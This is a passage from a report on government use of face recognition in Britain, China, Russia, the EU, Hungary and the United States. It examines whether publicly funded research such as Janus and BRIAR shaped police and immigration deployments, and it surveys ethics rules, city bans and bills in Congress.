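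That is one false alert per 270,000 faces, and fewer than one alert in a hundred was wrong. The Met avoids the many errors in the first section's example because its threshold is strict. The log also lists about 50 alerts that the Met counted as correct without confirming them. If all of those were wrong, the rate would still be only one false alert per 70,000 faces. The log does not count misses, and the best available guide to the miss rate is the laboratory's 21%.

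The Met's watch lists all held fewer than 10,000 faces up to the 2022 test, but most held between 17,000 and 19,000 in 2026. The lists also include people the police do not want to arrest. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, officers stopped 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their conditions, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). About half of the alerts in 2026 ended in an arrest.

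In the year to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition system raised ten false alerts, eight of them for Black people, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. Officers arrested none of the ten. The Met said the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant.

That conclusion depends on how many of the passers-by were Black. If 40% were, and everyone had the same risk of a false alert, Black people would receive eight or more of a year's ten false alerts only about once in 80 years. Black people make up about 13.5% of London's population, but the share is higher in many places where the vans go. A watch list with many Black faces could also produce the imbalance, even if the software worked equally well on every face.

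In February 2024, Metropolitan Police officers stopped Shaun Thompson near London Bridge after a false face recognition match. They did not arrest Thompson, who called the experience "intimidating". Thompson and Big Brother Watch challenged the Met in court and lost.

### Fixed cameras and national expansion

From October 2025 to March 2026 the Met used live facial recognition cameras mounted on lampposts and other street fixtures in Croydon, south London, while staff watched remotely. More than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). The Met planned to extend the scheme to the West End and Soho by the end of the year. The Home Office says crime in the trial area fell 10.5% from the year before, but the cameras' share of that fall is unknown without figures from comparable areas.

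A £320,000 trial by the British Transport Police, who cover the railways, scanned a similar number of faces, more than 500,000, but produced one false match and no arrests, according to Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026). At the Welsh port of Holyhead, a camera scanned 2,038 faces over three days in November 2025 without an alert, according to the government's *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025*. Deployments like these can find nobody even with accurate software, if the people on the watchlist don't pass the camera.

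In January 2026 the Home Office announced plans to increase the vans available to police from 10 to 50, alongside £115 million over three years for police AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Home Office announces sweeping police technology plans*. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* named at least 14 forces using facial recognition. Avon and Somerset Police (2026) planned a first deployment in Bath on 25 November, with equipment and advice from South Wales.

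The National Physical Laboratory (2026) tested a second live system, Corsight's Apollo 4, on the video the laboratory had recorded in 2022. Reusing that video makes the two products easy to compare, but a system's score on footage from five summer days in two cities may not predict its performance on a dark winter evening.

Every police force also searches stored images after a crime, though these searches get less attention. Trained operators use Cognitec's software to search the Police National Database, according to the Home Office's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55*. The laboratory found that, at one setting, the software's false alarm rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The government expects to offer forces a replacement in 2027.

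### China's camera programmes

The Chinese police began building Skynet, a network of city cameras, in the mid-2000s. A later program, Sharp Eyes, extended camera surveillance to villages and small towns. Its name comes from a Mao-era slogan about the watchful masses. In some villages, residents could watch the camera footage on their televisions and alert the police.

In May 2015 China's state planning body, the National Development and Reform Commission, and eight other central bodies set a deadline of 2020 for cameras to cover all key public places and share their video across the country. In December 2017 the industry ministry set a target for software to detect more than 97% of faces in "complex dynamic scenes" and correctly recognise more than 90% by 2020. These figures resemble Burge's targets for Janus, but the ministry gave no gallery size or false alarm rate, so nobody can tell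 how demanding its targets were.

In 2017 Chinese state television said Skynet had 20 million cameras. The market research firm IHS Markit estimated that all of China had 176 million surveillance cameras in 2016 and about 350 million in 2018. The IHS Markit totals include cameras in shops, offices and housing blocks, whose footage the police may never see, and many of the cameras have no face recognition. None of these figures measures how many faces the police search.

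In China, public money supported the research through universities, state institutes and investment. SenseTime grew out of a laboratory at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, and CloudWalk out of an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Both companies sell to the police, as do Megvii and Yitu, a start-up that won IARPA's 2017 prize for search accuracy. The largest shareholder in Hikvision, a leading camera maker, is a state-owned defence electronics group. It is therefore easier to document the link between research and police use in China than in the United States, but harder to trace a particular grant to a particular product.

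Most evidence about its use in China comes from journalists, leaks and foreign governments. In 2019 the New York Times reported that police in the central city of Sanmenxia had used software 500,000 times in a month to check whether people were Uighurs, a mostly Muslim minority. This is classification by appearance, a different task from identification, but the same cameras can be used for both. That October the United States restricted exports to Hikvision, SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu over their alleged part in the repression of Uighurs in the Xinjiang region.

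China has published no national miss rate or false alarm rate, and individual reported cases don't establish how often its systems work. In one error that became public in 2018, a system in Ningbo that displayed jaywalkers' faces on a screen misidentified the businesswoman Dong Mingzhu as a jaywalker after a camera captured her portrait in an advertisement on a passing bus. Police have also publicised successes, such as the arrest of a wanted man in a concert crowd of about 60,000 in Nanchang.

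### Moscow's cameras

Moscow's city government began testing face recognition on its street cameras in 2017 and expanded it in 2020. The network has since grown to more than 200,000 cameras, and the metro has its own system, Sfera. The suppliers include VisionLabs; NtechLab, which won two of IARPA's prizes in 2017; and Tevian, which was founded by researchers from Moscow State University. The state-owned defence conglomerate Rostec invested in NtechLab, as did Russia's sovereign wealth fund later.

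Moscow officials presented the city's face recognition system as a way to find criminals and missing people. In March 2020 Moscow police said it had also helped them catch about 200 people who had broken quarantine. Its use against protesters is the best documented, because those cases reached the courts. Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 Russian court cases and reported in 2023 that the cameras had played an important part in the arrests of hundreds of protesters. Reuters also reported that police had stopped people in the metro before demonstrations began.

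The case of Nikolay Glukhin shows how the searches work. In August 2019 Glukhin travelled on the metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed activist. Police found pictures of the journey on the messaging service Telegram, identified Glukhin and arrested him in the metro a week later. A court fined him for failing to give notice of a demonstration.

In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the Russian government neither confirmed nor denied using face recognition, but the European Court of Human Rights inferred that police had used it twice, first to identify Glukhin from pictures and then to find him in the metro. The inference is reasonable, since the government offered no other explanation for the quick identification, but no police record confirms it. The court found that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression.

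In April 2023 Moscow's military commissar, Maxim Loktev, told the state news agency TASS that the authorities were using the city's cameras to find men who avoided the draft. Lawyers and activists had reported men being stopped this way in the metro during the mobilisation of autumn 2022. The number of men found with the cameras is unknown, and Moscow has not published error rates for its street or metro cameras.

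### European research and border checks

The European Union has funded security research through grants with published budgets and aims. The projects in the table either studied biometric checks at borders or looked for threats in camera footage.

| Project | Years | EU grant | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| INDECT | 2009–2014 | about €11 million | Detect threats automatically in city camera footage and online |
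| FastPass | 2013–2017 | about €11 million | Develop a common design for automated border gates |
| PROTECT | 2016–2019 | about €5 million | Recognise travellers as they cross a border on foot or by car |
| iBorderCtrl | 2016–2019 | €4.5 million | Screen travellers in advance, partly by detecting lies from facial movements |
| D4FLY | 2019–2022 | about €7 million | Detect forged documents and verify identity on the move |

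PROTECT came closest to unconstrained recognition, because it tried to identify people without making them stop. Its travellers still cooperated and had an interest in being recognised. Unlike BRIAR, none of the five projects set out to identify people from 300 metres or from a drone. iBorderCtrl drew the most criticism, mainly for its lie detector. Patrick Breyer, a member of the European Parliament, sued for the project's documents and won partial access.

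The EU's largest use of face images is at its borders. Its Entry/Exit System, which began in October 2025, records the faces and fingerprints of short-stay visitors from outside the EU. Its stated purpose, much like that of CBP's exit trial at Progreso, is to find people who overstay and to stop identity fraud.

The clearest measurement of unconstrained face recognition in the EU comes from Germany, where federal police tested three products on volunteers at Berlin's Südkreuz station in 2017 and 2018. The government announced an average recognition rate of 80% and a false alarm rate below 0.1%. At a station with 90,000 passengers a day, that rate could still produce up to 90 false alerts daily. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, objected that the 80% figure required combining all three products, and that the best single product averaged 68.5%. The interior ministry later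 dropped a plan for wider use from its draft police law.

### Hungary's 2025 law

A 2015 law created Hungary's national face register. The register draws on photographs from official documents such as identity cards and passports, and the Hungarian Institute for Forensic Sciences runs the searches.

In March 2025 Hungary's parliament banned assemblies that break the country's rules on showing homosexuality to children. Attending a banned event became an offence with a fine of up to 200,000 forints (about €500), and police could use face recognition to identify those who took part. The government described the ban as child protection. Critics argued that its main purpose was to stop the annual Pride march in Budapest and frighten people away.

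Police banned the march, but the city's mayor held it as a municipal event on 28 June. Organisers estimated that well over 100,000 people came, far more than in earlier years. In July the police announced that they would not fine participants. The government had used the law to threaten people with fines based on face searches, but no such fine is known to have resulted from the march. Some people may still have stayed at home for fear of being fined.

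### How the cases compare

| | Public money for research | Main deployment | Published error rates | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Tests of purchased software | 4.6 million faces in London, January–October 2026 | Misses from one test, false alerts from police logs | Finding wanted people and protecting the public |
| China | Universities, state institutes and investment | At least 20 million Skynet cameras by 2017 | No national figures | Public safety and social order |
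| Moscow | Investment in a supplier | More than 200,000 city cameras, plus the metro | None | Catching criminals, finding missing people |
| EU | Grants, mostly for border checks | Entry/Exit System for non-EU visitors | Separate trials, such as Berlin's | Border control and preventing fraud |
| Hungary | Not documented | Searches of a national face register | None | Child protection, in the 2025 law |

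Every government in the table describes its purpose as safety, crime control or border control, so the stated purpose is a poor guide to actual use. The gallery being searched matters more. British police use vans to search for people already on a list, and everyone else should pass without the police learning who they are. Hungarian police can start with a picture of somebody at a demonstration and search a register that covers most of the population. Police used both methods in Glukhin's case, first identifying him by his face and then watching for his face in the metro.

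Searching a population register also produces more errors than searching a watch list. The Met recorded one false alert per 270,000 faces using watch lists of about 18,000. With the same software, threshold and picture quality, a register of 10 million would give about one false alert per 500 people who were not in it, such as foreign visitors to a march.

Britain relies mainly on its policy on who goes on a watch list to prevent the same shift. The Met's policy allows deployments to find missing people or act on intelligence about a particular suspect, but the 2026 log contains none of either kind. It classes 280 deployments as policing crime hotspots and 15 as protecting events, including football matches and the Carnival. An officer could add protesters to a watch list without changing the cameras or the software, and only the rules on who can be listed would prevent it.

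## Whether the research shaped the later use

Public money paid for both the first FERET photographs and ICE's street scans more than thirty years later, but that alone doesn't show that one led to the other. Agencies may have adopted tools that public research produced, or they may have bought what companies were building for their own markets anyway. No one can observe what would have happened without FERET, Janus and BRIAR.

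Research could have reached an agency in several ways, and these can be checked. The agency may have received the software itself, or bought a product because it scored well in a public test. Researchers may have left a programme to found or join a supplier. Developers anywhere in the world may have improved their products using a benchmark that a programme published.

### Software handed to agencies

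PittPatt and Horus are the best documented cases of direct transfer from research to government use. Intelligence and law enforcement agencies adapted PittPatt, which Carnegie Mellon University had developed with federal money, and Janus work reached a Pentagon office and several other agencies through Horus. The Justice Department was also formally tied to Janus by a memorandum of understanding. Under it, the National Institute of Justice and IARPA exchanged information to help guide the programme and to work out how its results applied to the institute's own face recognition work. Police needs could therefore influence Janus, although IARPA described its mission in terms of foreign adversaries.

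This is good evidence that agencies received the software but poor evidence that it changed what they did, because no published case names a person whom an agency found with PittPatt or Horus. The largest documented uses run on commercial products. CBP, ICE and the police in London and South Wales use NEC's software. British forces search their national database with Cognitec's, and the FBI and ICE's investigators pay for Clearview AI. Even Gizmodo, in an article hostile to Janus, wrote that it was unclear whether the face recognition in use at some 20 federal agencies had any connection to the tools in the released papers. If direct transfer mattered, it probably mattered most in military and intelligence work, where agencies disclose least.

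### Public tests that steer purchases

The National Institute of Justice describes public testing as a feedback loop in which government agencies help drive the research, universities and companies submit their algorithms to NIST, NIST identifies the best ones, and government users benefit from them. After the 2018 vendor test, Patrick Grother concluded that "end users will need to update their technology".

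Kimberly Del Greco, a senior official in the FBI's criminal justice information division, told a House committee in June 2019 that the bureau had used NIST's 2018 results to choose the replacement for its old search software. This is the clearest case of publicly funded work deciding what an agency runs. Vendors seem to think such cases are common, since companies like IDEMIA publicise every high placing in NIST's tests.

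The FBI had already been searching faces for years when NIST's test influenced which product it bought. Without the test, the bureau would have kept its old software or relied on what vendors told it. There is no known case of an agency starting to search faces because of a NIST result. Test scores may encourage use less directly, by giving officials a number to cite when somebody asks whether the technology works, but that number can describe a different task from the one in question. For instance, NEC's results on posed portraits are weak evidence of the accuracy of ICE's scans in the street, which ICE has not tested.

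Testing also produces facts that vendors would rather not publicize, such as the demographic gaps in false matches that NIST reported in 2019. Buyers who don't check systems themselves can get into serious trouble. Hom and colleagues give the example of Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain whose system produced thousands of false matches, according to the Federal Trade Commission. In December 2023 the commission banned the company from using face surveillance for five years, saying it had deployed the technology without reasonable safeguards.

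### Researchers who became suppliers

Brendan Klare, the first author of the paper that introduced IJB-A, co-founded Rank One Computing in 2015, the year the paper appeared. The company, now called ROC, sells face recognition to American police and took part in NIST's 2024 video test. In 2020 the New York Times reported that the Michigan State Police search system that led Detroit officers to Robert Williams, who was wrongfully arrested, contained algorithms from Rank One and NEC. The image used in the search came from a shop's security camera and was taken without the subject's cooperation. Klare's benchmark addressed the general problem of recognizing faces in such images.

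The move from building the benchmark to supplying software is documented, but its importance is harder to judge. Klare had already specialised in face recognition as a doctoral student at Michigan State University. IJB-A's makers must have learned a good deal about which pictures software fails on, and that would be useful to any developer. Yet Rank One didn't start with an obvious lead, since most of its improvement in NIST's mugshot searches came after 2018. Even without Rank One, Michigan would have had a search tool, because its system also included NEC's algorithm.

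Other researchers also moved into industry. Google bought the company behind PittPatt in 2011, Maryland's Janus team had a spin-off company, and SenseTime grew out of a university laboratory in Hong Kong. Such careers are normal in engineering. They show that publicly funded laboratories trained some of the people who now sell the technology, but not that the companies would otherwise have lacked capable staff.

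### Open benchmarks and published methods

Any laboratory could download the Janus benchmarks until 2023, and developers in many countries reported their scores on them. This is the widest of the possible links between research and use, and the hardest to trace, because it is impossible to tell from a finished product which pictures its makers tested it on.

IARPA's 2017 prize challenge is a partial test of whether research shaped later use, because two of the winners, NtechLab and Yitu, sold to the police. According to Route Fifty, NtechLab's chief executive, Mikhail Ivanov, said after the contest that Russian law enforcement was already using the company's software to identify criminals in camera footage. Yitu's technology was also in use for public safety. An American intelligence agency gave both companies prizes and publicity, but they were supplying the Russian and Chinese police before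 they won.

Published methods probably mattered more. When the New York Times revealed Clearview AI in 2020, it reported that the company had derived its algorithm from academic papers. Private investors funded the company, but its engineers could build on published research by universities, companies and government programmes. Janus contributed to that research because IARPA required its contractors to publish. Nobody has established whether Clearview's engineers used any Janus papers.

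### Patents that cite computer vision papers

In a 2025 *Nature* study, Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Abeba Birhane and colleagues looked for the influence of research on a much larger scale. They collected more than 19,000 papers from the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR), a leading conference in the field, for the years 1990 to 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cite them. According to Scimex's summary, *Big Brother IS watching you!*, the number of papers contributing to surveillance patents rose fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s. In a random sample of 100 papers and patents, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about people. The researchers also found that papers often described human beings in vague terms, such as "objects".

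The United States produced the most such papers, followed by China and Britain. According to Trinity College Dublin, where Birhane works, the leading institutions were Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon University, MIT, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and the Chinese University of Hong Kong. MIT and Illinois held FERET contracts, and Carnegie Mellon built PittPatt and worked on BRIAR. But Microsoft, a private company, comes first. Large laboratories like these publish across computer vision, so they would rank high on almost any count.

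The study is good evidence that surveillance inventors commonly draw on academic computer vision, but it can't show that the papers caused the surveillance. A patent may cite a paper as background, or to explain how the invention differs from it, and many patents never become products. The conference also published many more papers over the period, which accounts for part of the fivefold rise. The study tracks papers, not grants, so it can't separate the work that IARPA or DARPA funded from the rest.

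*The Weaponization of Computer Vision* (Garcia and Katirai, 2026) lists 469 companies and research institutes that sponsored the three main computer vision conferences between 2004 and 2024. It reports documented ties to military or surveillance work for 44% of them, and about 30% of those with ties did not disclose them publicly. The 44% includes conglomerates for which such work is a sideline as well as arms makers, so it shows how common the ties are but not how extensive each sponsor's involvement is. Sponsorship also gives a company access to researchers, but this does not prove that it changed what they study. Although Garcia and Katirai are critics of the field, they write that private interests have overtaken military ones as the main drivers of AI research, which weakens the claim that public programmes alone set its direction.

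### Police contracts in China

The best causal evidence comes from China, and much of it concerns the effect of police use on the technology. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) studied whether companies that gain access to police data go on to develop more commercial software. They searched nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found that 1,095 of the 7,837 Chinese face recognition software companies they identified had received at least one. In August 2018, for example, a police department in Heilongjiang, in the north-east, ordered a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million face images.

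Companies that win contracts differ from those that don't, so a direct comparison of the two groups would mislead. The economists instead compared companies whose first police contract came from a prefecture (an administrative area the size of a large city or region) with many surveillance cameras per person and companies whose first contract came from one with few. They called the contracts data-rich and data-scarce. In simplified notation, their model is

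*y* = Σₖ *b*ₖ*D*ₖ + Σₖ *c*ₖ*D*ₖ*R* + *α* + *γ* + *ε*.

*y* is the number of commercial products a company has released so far. *D*ₖ is 1 if the company is *k* half-years from its first contract and 0 otherwise, and *R* is 1 if that contract was data-rich. *α* accounts for whatever affects all companies at a given time, *γ* accounts for whatever is permanent about one company, and *ε* is the remaining error. The coefficients *b*ₖ measure growth after a data-scarce contract, and *c*ₖ measure the extra growth after a data-rich one.

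| Time since first police contract | Commercial products after a data-scarce contract | Extra after a data-rich one | Government products after a data-scarce contract | Extra after a data-rich one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.2 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| 2 years | 4.0 | 0.8 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| 3 years | 5.8 | 1.9 | 5.6 | 2.9 |

After three years, companies with data-rich contracts had released 1.9 more commercial products than the others (plus or minus about 1.1), an increase of 20.2% over the level before the contract. The two groups had been growing at similar rates before the contracts, which supports the view that the data-rich contracts caused the difference. A Chinese founder's remark in 2019 also supports this view: "Government data are the biggest source of data for AI firms like us."

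The economist Matilde Bombardini discussed an early draft at a conference. In *Discussion of Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2021)*, Bombardini (2021) called it creative and important but was puzzled by its measure of data, cameras per person, which can rate a small city as richer in data than a large one with twice as many cameras. In the published version, Beraja and colleagues defend the measure, arguing that a dense network films the same faces repeatedly, and report that a plain count of cameras gives the same result. Bombardini also raised a rival explanation, that prefectures with many cameras might choose companies with better prospects. Beraja and colleagues reduce this worry by controlling for each company's age, funding and earlier output, but concede that they cannot directly control for unobserved changes in the companies.

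The sorting of products is another weak point. A neural network classified them as commercial or government, with a median accuracy of 72%. If it labeled some police products as commercial, part of the commercial increase would not be real. To test this, the economists kept only the products that the network classified with high confidence, and the result held.

In a related study, *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) found that local police bought more face recognition after episodes of unrest. Companies that won police contracts in places with recent unrest had produced about ten more software products two years later, an increase of 48.6%, and were three times as likely to begin exporting. Unrest might be more common in places that are thriving for other reasons, so the economists also predicted unrest from local weather, which affects whether people protest, and got similar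 results. In a footnote, they deny that China's AI innovation is rooted mainly in repression.

Through exports, one state's demand for surveillance AI can affect its use in other countries. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) counts 1,636 surveillance AI deals from 2008 to 2021 between exporters in 36 countries and buyers in 136. China accounted for 250 and the United States for 215. Autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy from China, and more so in years of unrest, while American exports showed no such pattern. The data come largely from company announcements and news reports, and each deal counts equally, whether it is a small sale or a national camera network.

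Together, the Chinese studies show that a government can speed up a technology by buying it and sharing data, without a research programme like Janus. They don't measure the effect of research grants, so they neither support nor refute a claim about IARPA. The nearest American parallel is an Army laboratory's retraining of Janus software on Defense Department photographs, which made it much more accurate on that department's pictures. There is no sign that this work gave a company a commercial product.

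### What would have happened without the programmes

There is a strong case that publicly funded research was not decisive. Deep neural networks, graphics processors and billions of photographs on social media transformed face recognition in the same years as Janus, and companies supplied most of the processors and photographs. By 2018, according to the National Institute of Justice, 25 developers had software that outperformed the best available in 2014. Janus had only a few prime contractors, so most of these developers must have improved without its contracts. By 2020 the institute had stopped issuing new grants for face algorithms.

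IARPA also tightened its own target in response to progress it had not started. Janus originally aimed for a final false match rate of one in 10,000. By late 2017 IARPA had changed that to one in ten million, a thousand times stricter. Its programme manager, Chris Boehnen, credited deep learning and graphics processors, and Route Fifty traced the change to research published in 2012, before Janus began. Maryland's 2018 system still fell well short of the new goal on IJB-C.

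Anil Jain of Michigan State University, a leading figure in the field, named seven causes of the recent progress for the institute's history: the mass of face images online, cheap crowdsourced labelling, deep networks, NIST's vendor test, better hardware, large government investment and Janus. Jain had received grants from the institute and co-authored the IJB-A paper, so he had little reason to play down Janus. But his list contradicts a purely commercial account, because three of the seven causes are public programmes. Deep learning also owed something to public money, since the 2012 breakthrough came from the University of Toronto, though from general research and not from a project to identify people.

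Public funding probably made the most difference where no one else would have paid for the research. In 1993 the market for face recognition was tiny, and FERET gave laboratories common photographs and a fair test that no company had an incentive to provide. By 2014 there was a large market for software to unlock phones, sort photographs and check passengers, so Janus may have brought the work on difficult poses forward by a few years at most. Hardly any commercial customer needs to recognise a face through 500 metres of turbulent air, so much less research on long-range recognition would exist without HumanID and BRIAR.

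The causal argument is therefore strongest for long-range recognition, which has no documented operational use, and weakest for phone scans and searches of good photographs, which are used most. Critics who blame the research programmes for today's face searches have to explain why agencies would not have bought the same commercial products anyway. Defenders of the programmes can't argue that BRIAR's work would have happened anyway, because nobody else was likely to do it on the same scale. If an agency does deploy long-range identification, public funding will have been a large part of the reason.

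### From TACIDS to Mobile Fortify

The best criticism of the programmes is that a funder chooses which problems get solved, and its choice attracts data, students and careers. This criticism holds whoever deserves credit for the accuracy. In 2013 the National Institute of Justice gave Carnegie Mellon University a grant for software to recognise faces in poor light or at an angle, and the project's title described it as a tool for generating law enforcement leads. The same money could have funded software that detects when an image is too poor to search. Critics also argue that new capabilities arrive before the laws that should govern them.

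Comparing TACIDS with Mobile Fortify is a fair test of both claims, because both systems let officers photograph people they have stopped and search government records for a match. The National Institute of Justice chose this problem 18 years before ICE took it up. But no known document connects the projects, and most police forces would have thought of photographing people without identity papers once phones had cameras. Both systems photograph people at close range, so neither needed the research on recognizing distant or partly hidden faces done under Janus and BRIAR.

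The research is more likely to have shaped the later use through border control. The 2002 vendor test was meant to inform the design of the entry and exit system, and a Homeland Security office concerned with air travellers helped to pay for NIST's 2015 video test, which included a boarding gate. CBP then built the Traveler Verification Service for airports, and Mobile Fortify sends its pictures to that service. These facts are documented, but it is an inference that each influenced the next. Better software was necessary to search hundreds of millions of records. NEC, the private company that supplies the software, has competed in NIST's tests for years.

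The research did not simply move too fast for the law. Congress had 18 years after the TACIDS grant to write rules for phone searches, and in 2003 it had stopped Total Information Awareness within months. Critics can reply that a small pilot causes no scandal and attracts no legislation, and that the tool then remains available to later officials with different aims. Events in 2025 fit that reply. Mobile Fortify became so contentious because ICE decided to treat a match as definitive and Homeland Security's own limits on face recognition were removed. Officials could make both changes without new research because the software and the photographs already existed.

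## Rules for the research and rules for its use

ICE took a system built for border gates and began using it on people in the street, and no federal law prevented this. A government that wanted to prevent such a change could act at five points: when an agency pays for research, when researchers collect faces, when they publish, when an agency buys software and when officers use it. By December 2026, some rules existed at each point.

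| Point of control | Main rules in December 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Reviews inside the funding agency, and annual budgets | Nobody outside government has to examine likely later uses |
| Data collection | Ethics boards, Illinois's biometric law, EU data protection law | Public photographs usually escape American ethics review |
| Publication | Conference and journal codes | No effect on companies or agencies that don't publish |
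| Purchase | Council approval in some American cities, voluntary NIST tests | No federal law on buying face search |
| Deployment | EU AI Act, American city and state laws, British case law and police policies | No specific statute for American federal agencies or British police |

### Ethics boards and public photographs

Most American agencies that fund studies of people apply a regulation called the Common Rule. A board at the researcher's institution must approve the study, weigh the risks to participants and check that they have agreed to take part. The rule covers identifiable information only when it is private, and exempts the reuse of information that anyone can obtain. A photograph on an open web page normally counts as public. Oak Ridge needed a board's approval to film volunteers for BRIAR, who already knew what the pictures were for, but the makers of the Janus benchmarks could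 download pictures of campaigners and journalists without that approval.

The Common Rule also tells boards not to count the long-range effects of applying new knowledge, such as effects on public policy, among the risks of a study. A board could ask how Oak Ridge would keep its volunteers safe in the January cold, but not what a police force might later do with the software. The limit is practical, since a few academics and lay members at one institution are badly placed to predict which agency will adopt a method in ten years, but it leaves the question of later use to the funder.

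Boards can act when researchers exceed their permission. In 2019 Duke University found that a team had gone beyond what its board had approved by filming people outdoors on campus and putting the footage online, and the team withdrew the collection. In the same year Microsoft withdrew MS-Celeb-1M, the source of most of the training pictures for Maryland's Janus system. Other laboratories already had copies of both collections and kept using them.

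Privacy law covers some of what ethics review leaves out. Since 2008 Illinois has required private companies to get written consent before they collect a person's face template. People who found their Flickr pictures in an IBM research collection sued under that law. In 2022 regulators in Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview AI €20 million under EU data protection law. The EU's AI Act now bans software that builds face recognition databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or camera footage. These laws do not stop American federal agencies from buying access to such databases.

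### Review inside the intelligence agencies

In 2004 Congress created the post of civil liberties protection officer in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, IARPA's parent body. The officer's duties include making sure that new technology does not erode privacy protections, and IARPA consults the officer's staff about its programmes. The published accounts of Janus and BRIAR do not include the staff's findings, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone asked which domestic agencies might receive the software, or what the answer was.

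The 2003 inquiry into Total Information Awareness was more open, because Congress forced the Department of Defense to publish a report. Most of what the public knows about HumanID's purposes comes from that report. IARPA has never had to write a similar report about Janus.

### Conference codes and a survey of researchers

In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, began to require authors to discuss the wider effects of their work. It now also tells them in its ethics code to stop using datasets that their creators have withdrawn, except to audit them. The code is hard to apply to the Janus benchmarks because NIST announced only that it had stopped distributing them. A reviewer cannot tell from that notice whether NIST stopped because of consent, copyright or the cost of hosting the data.

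Conference codes also influence only authors who want to publish. A company loses little by keeping its methods secret, and an intelligence agency may prefer secrecy. If stricter codes pushed such work out of the open literature, outsiders would know less about what the software can do.

Researchers disagree about consent. In 2020 the journal Nature surveyed 480 people who worked on face recognition, computer vision and AI. About 40% thought that researchers should get informed consent before putting someone's face in a collection, and more than half thought it unnecessary. People who answer such surveys may care more about ethics than their colleagues, so support in the field as a whole could be lower. A common objection to a consent rule is that accurate software needs millions of faces, too many people to ask. Consent is feasible for a benchmark, since Oak Ridge found well over a thousand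 willing people for a BRIAR test collection. But FarSight's developers still trained their face network on pictures taken from the web.

### A proposed federal regulator

In 2020, Erik Learned-Miller, the researcher who wondered what the intelligence agencies wanted to do with Janus, published *Facial Recognition Technologies in the Wild* with Vicente Ordóñez, Jamie Morgenstern and Joy Buolamwini. The paper called for a federal office to regulate the technology, modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines and medical devices in the United States. A developer would state what its product is for, the office would assign that purpose to a risk class, and products in the riskiest class would need evidence and approval before anyone could sell them.

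Tying approval to a purpose would directly address function creep. Approval to match passengers with the 300 people booked on a flight would not cover searching 250 million records from an officer's phone, because the task and its likely errors are different. The office could also collect reports of wrongful arrests, much as the existing agency collects reports of faulty devices, so counting those arrests would no longer depend on lawsuits.

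Congress has not created the office. Its position would also be awkward, because its head would probably answer to the same president as the head of ICE. The medical model also lets doctors prescribe an approved medicine for purposes the regulator never examined. A face recognition office would need the power to stop police from using an approved system in that way.

### American city bans and state laws

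In May 2019 San Francisco became the first American city to ban its own departments from using face recognition. Oakland, Boston, Minneapolis and others followed, and Portland, Oregon, extended its ban to private businesses open to the public. None of these laws applies to the FBI or ICE, because a city can regulate only its own staff and the businesses within its limits.

Several places later loosened their rules. New Orleans banned police face searches in December 2020 and in 2022, when murders were rising, allowed them again for violent crimes. Virginia passed a near-total ban on local police use in 2021 and replaced it a year later with a law that permits listed uses. Vermont made an exception to its moratorium for investigations of child sexual exploitation. California let its ban on face recognition in police body cameras lapse at the start of 2023.

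Officers have also got around the bans that remain. In 2024 the Washington Post reported that police in San Francisco and Austin had asked neighbouring forces to run searches that their own cities prohibited. In 2025 it reported that officers in New Orleans had been receiving live alerts from a private camera network, although the city's law allowed only searches for particular suspects. The police chief suspended the alerts.

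By early 2025 about 15 states had laws limiting police use of face recognition. Maine's 2021 law, among the strictest, requires officers to have probable cause to believe that the person in the picture committed a serious crime and to send the search through a state office or the FBI. They may not treat a match alone as grounds for arrest. Washington State requires a warrant for continuous tracking in most cases. Virginia's 2022 law requires software that found at least 98% of true matches in a relevant NIST test, with little variation between demographic groups, but sets no limit on false alarms. Software that returns somebody for every search could meet the 98% figure, as the police candidate lists in the first section show.

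### Bills in Congress

Democrats introduced the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act in 2020 and again in 2021. Senator Ed Markey and Representative Pramila Jayapal reintroduced it in March 2023, within hours of the Washington Post's article on the Janus papers, and the ACLU backed it, according to Common Dreams. The bill, which has never become law, would stop federal agencies from using the technology until Congress passed a law allowing it, and would withhold some police grants from states and cities without a similar ban.

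A narrower bill followed on 5 February 2026. Its sponsors, listed in *Markey, Jayapal, Merkley, Wyden Introduce Bill to Ban ICE and CBP Use* (2026) from Pramila Jayapal's office, include Senator Ron Wyden, whose 2003 proposal led to the end of Total Information Awareness. Under the US Senate's *ICE Out of Our Faces Act*, no immigration officer could "acquire, possess, access, or use" face recognition in the United States, or information that another organisation had obtained with it. The ban would cover ICE, CBP, their contractors and local police working under the 287(g) programme. It would also apply to gait and voice recognition, but not to fingerprints taken by touch.

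The agencies would have 30 days to delete everything they had collected for such systems, including the scans that CBP now keeps for 15 years. The federal government could not use information obtained in breach of the ban as evidence, except in a case about the breach itself. People harmed by a violation could sue for damages, as could state attorneys general on behalf of their residents. Congress has not passed the bill.

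The bill has no exception for child exploitation cases or passport checks. Read literally, it would end street scans, face comparison at airports and the exit trial at Progreso, and would probably stop Homeland Security Investigations from using Clearview to identify abused children. It would not affect IARPA, the FBI or the Defense Department. The sponsors could add exceptions, but an exception for the border would leave CBP with the software and galleries it used to build Mobile Fortify.

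### The National Academies' recommendations

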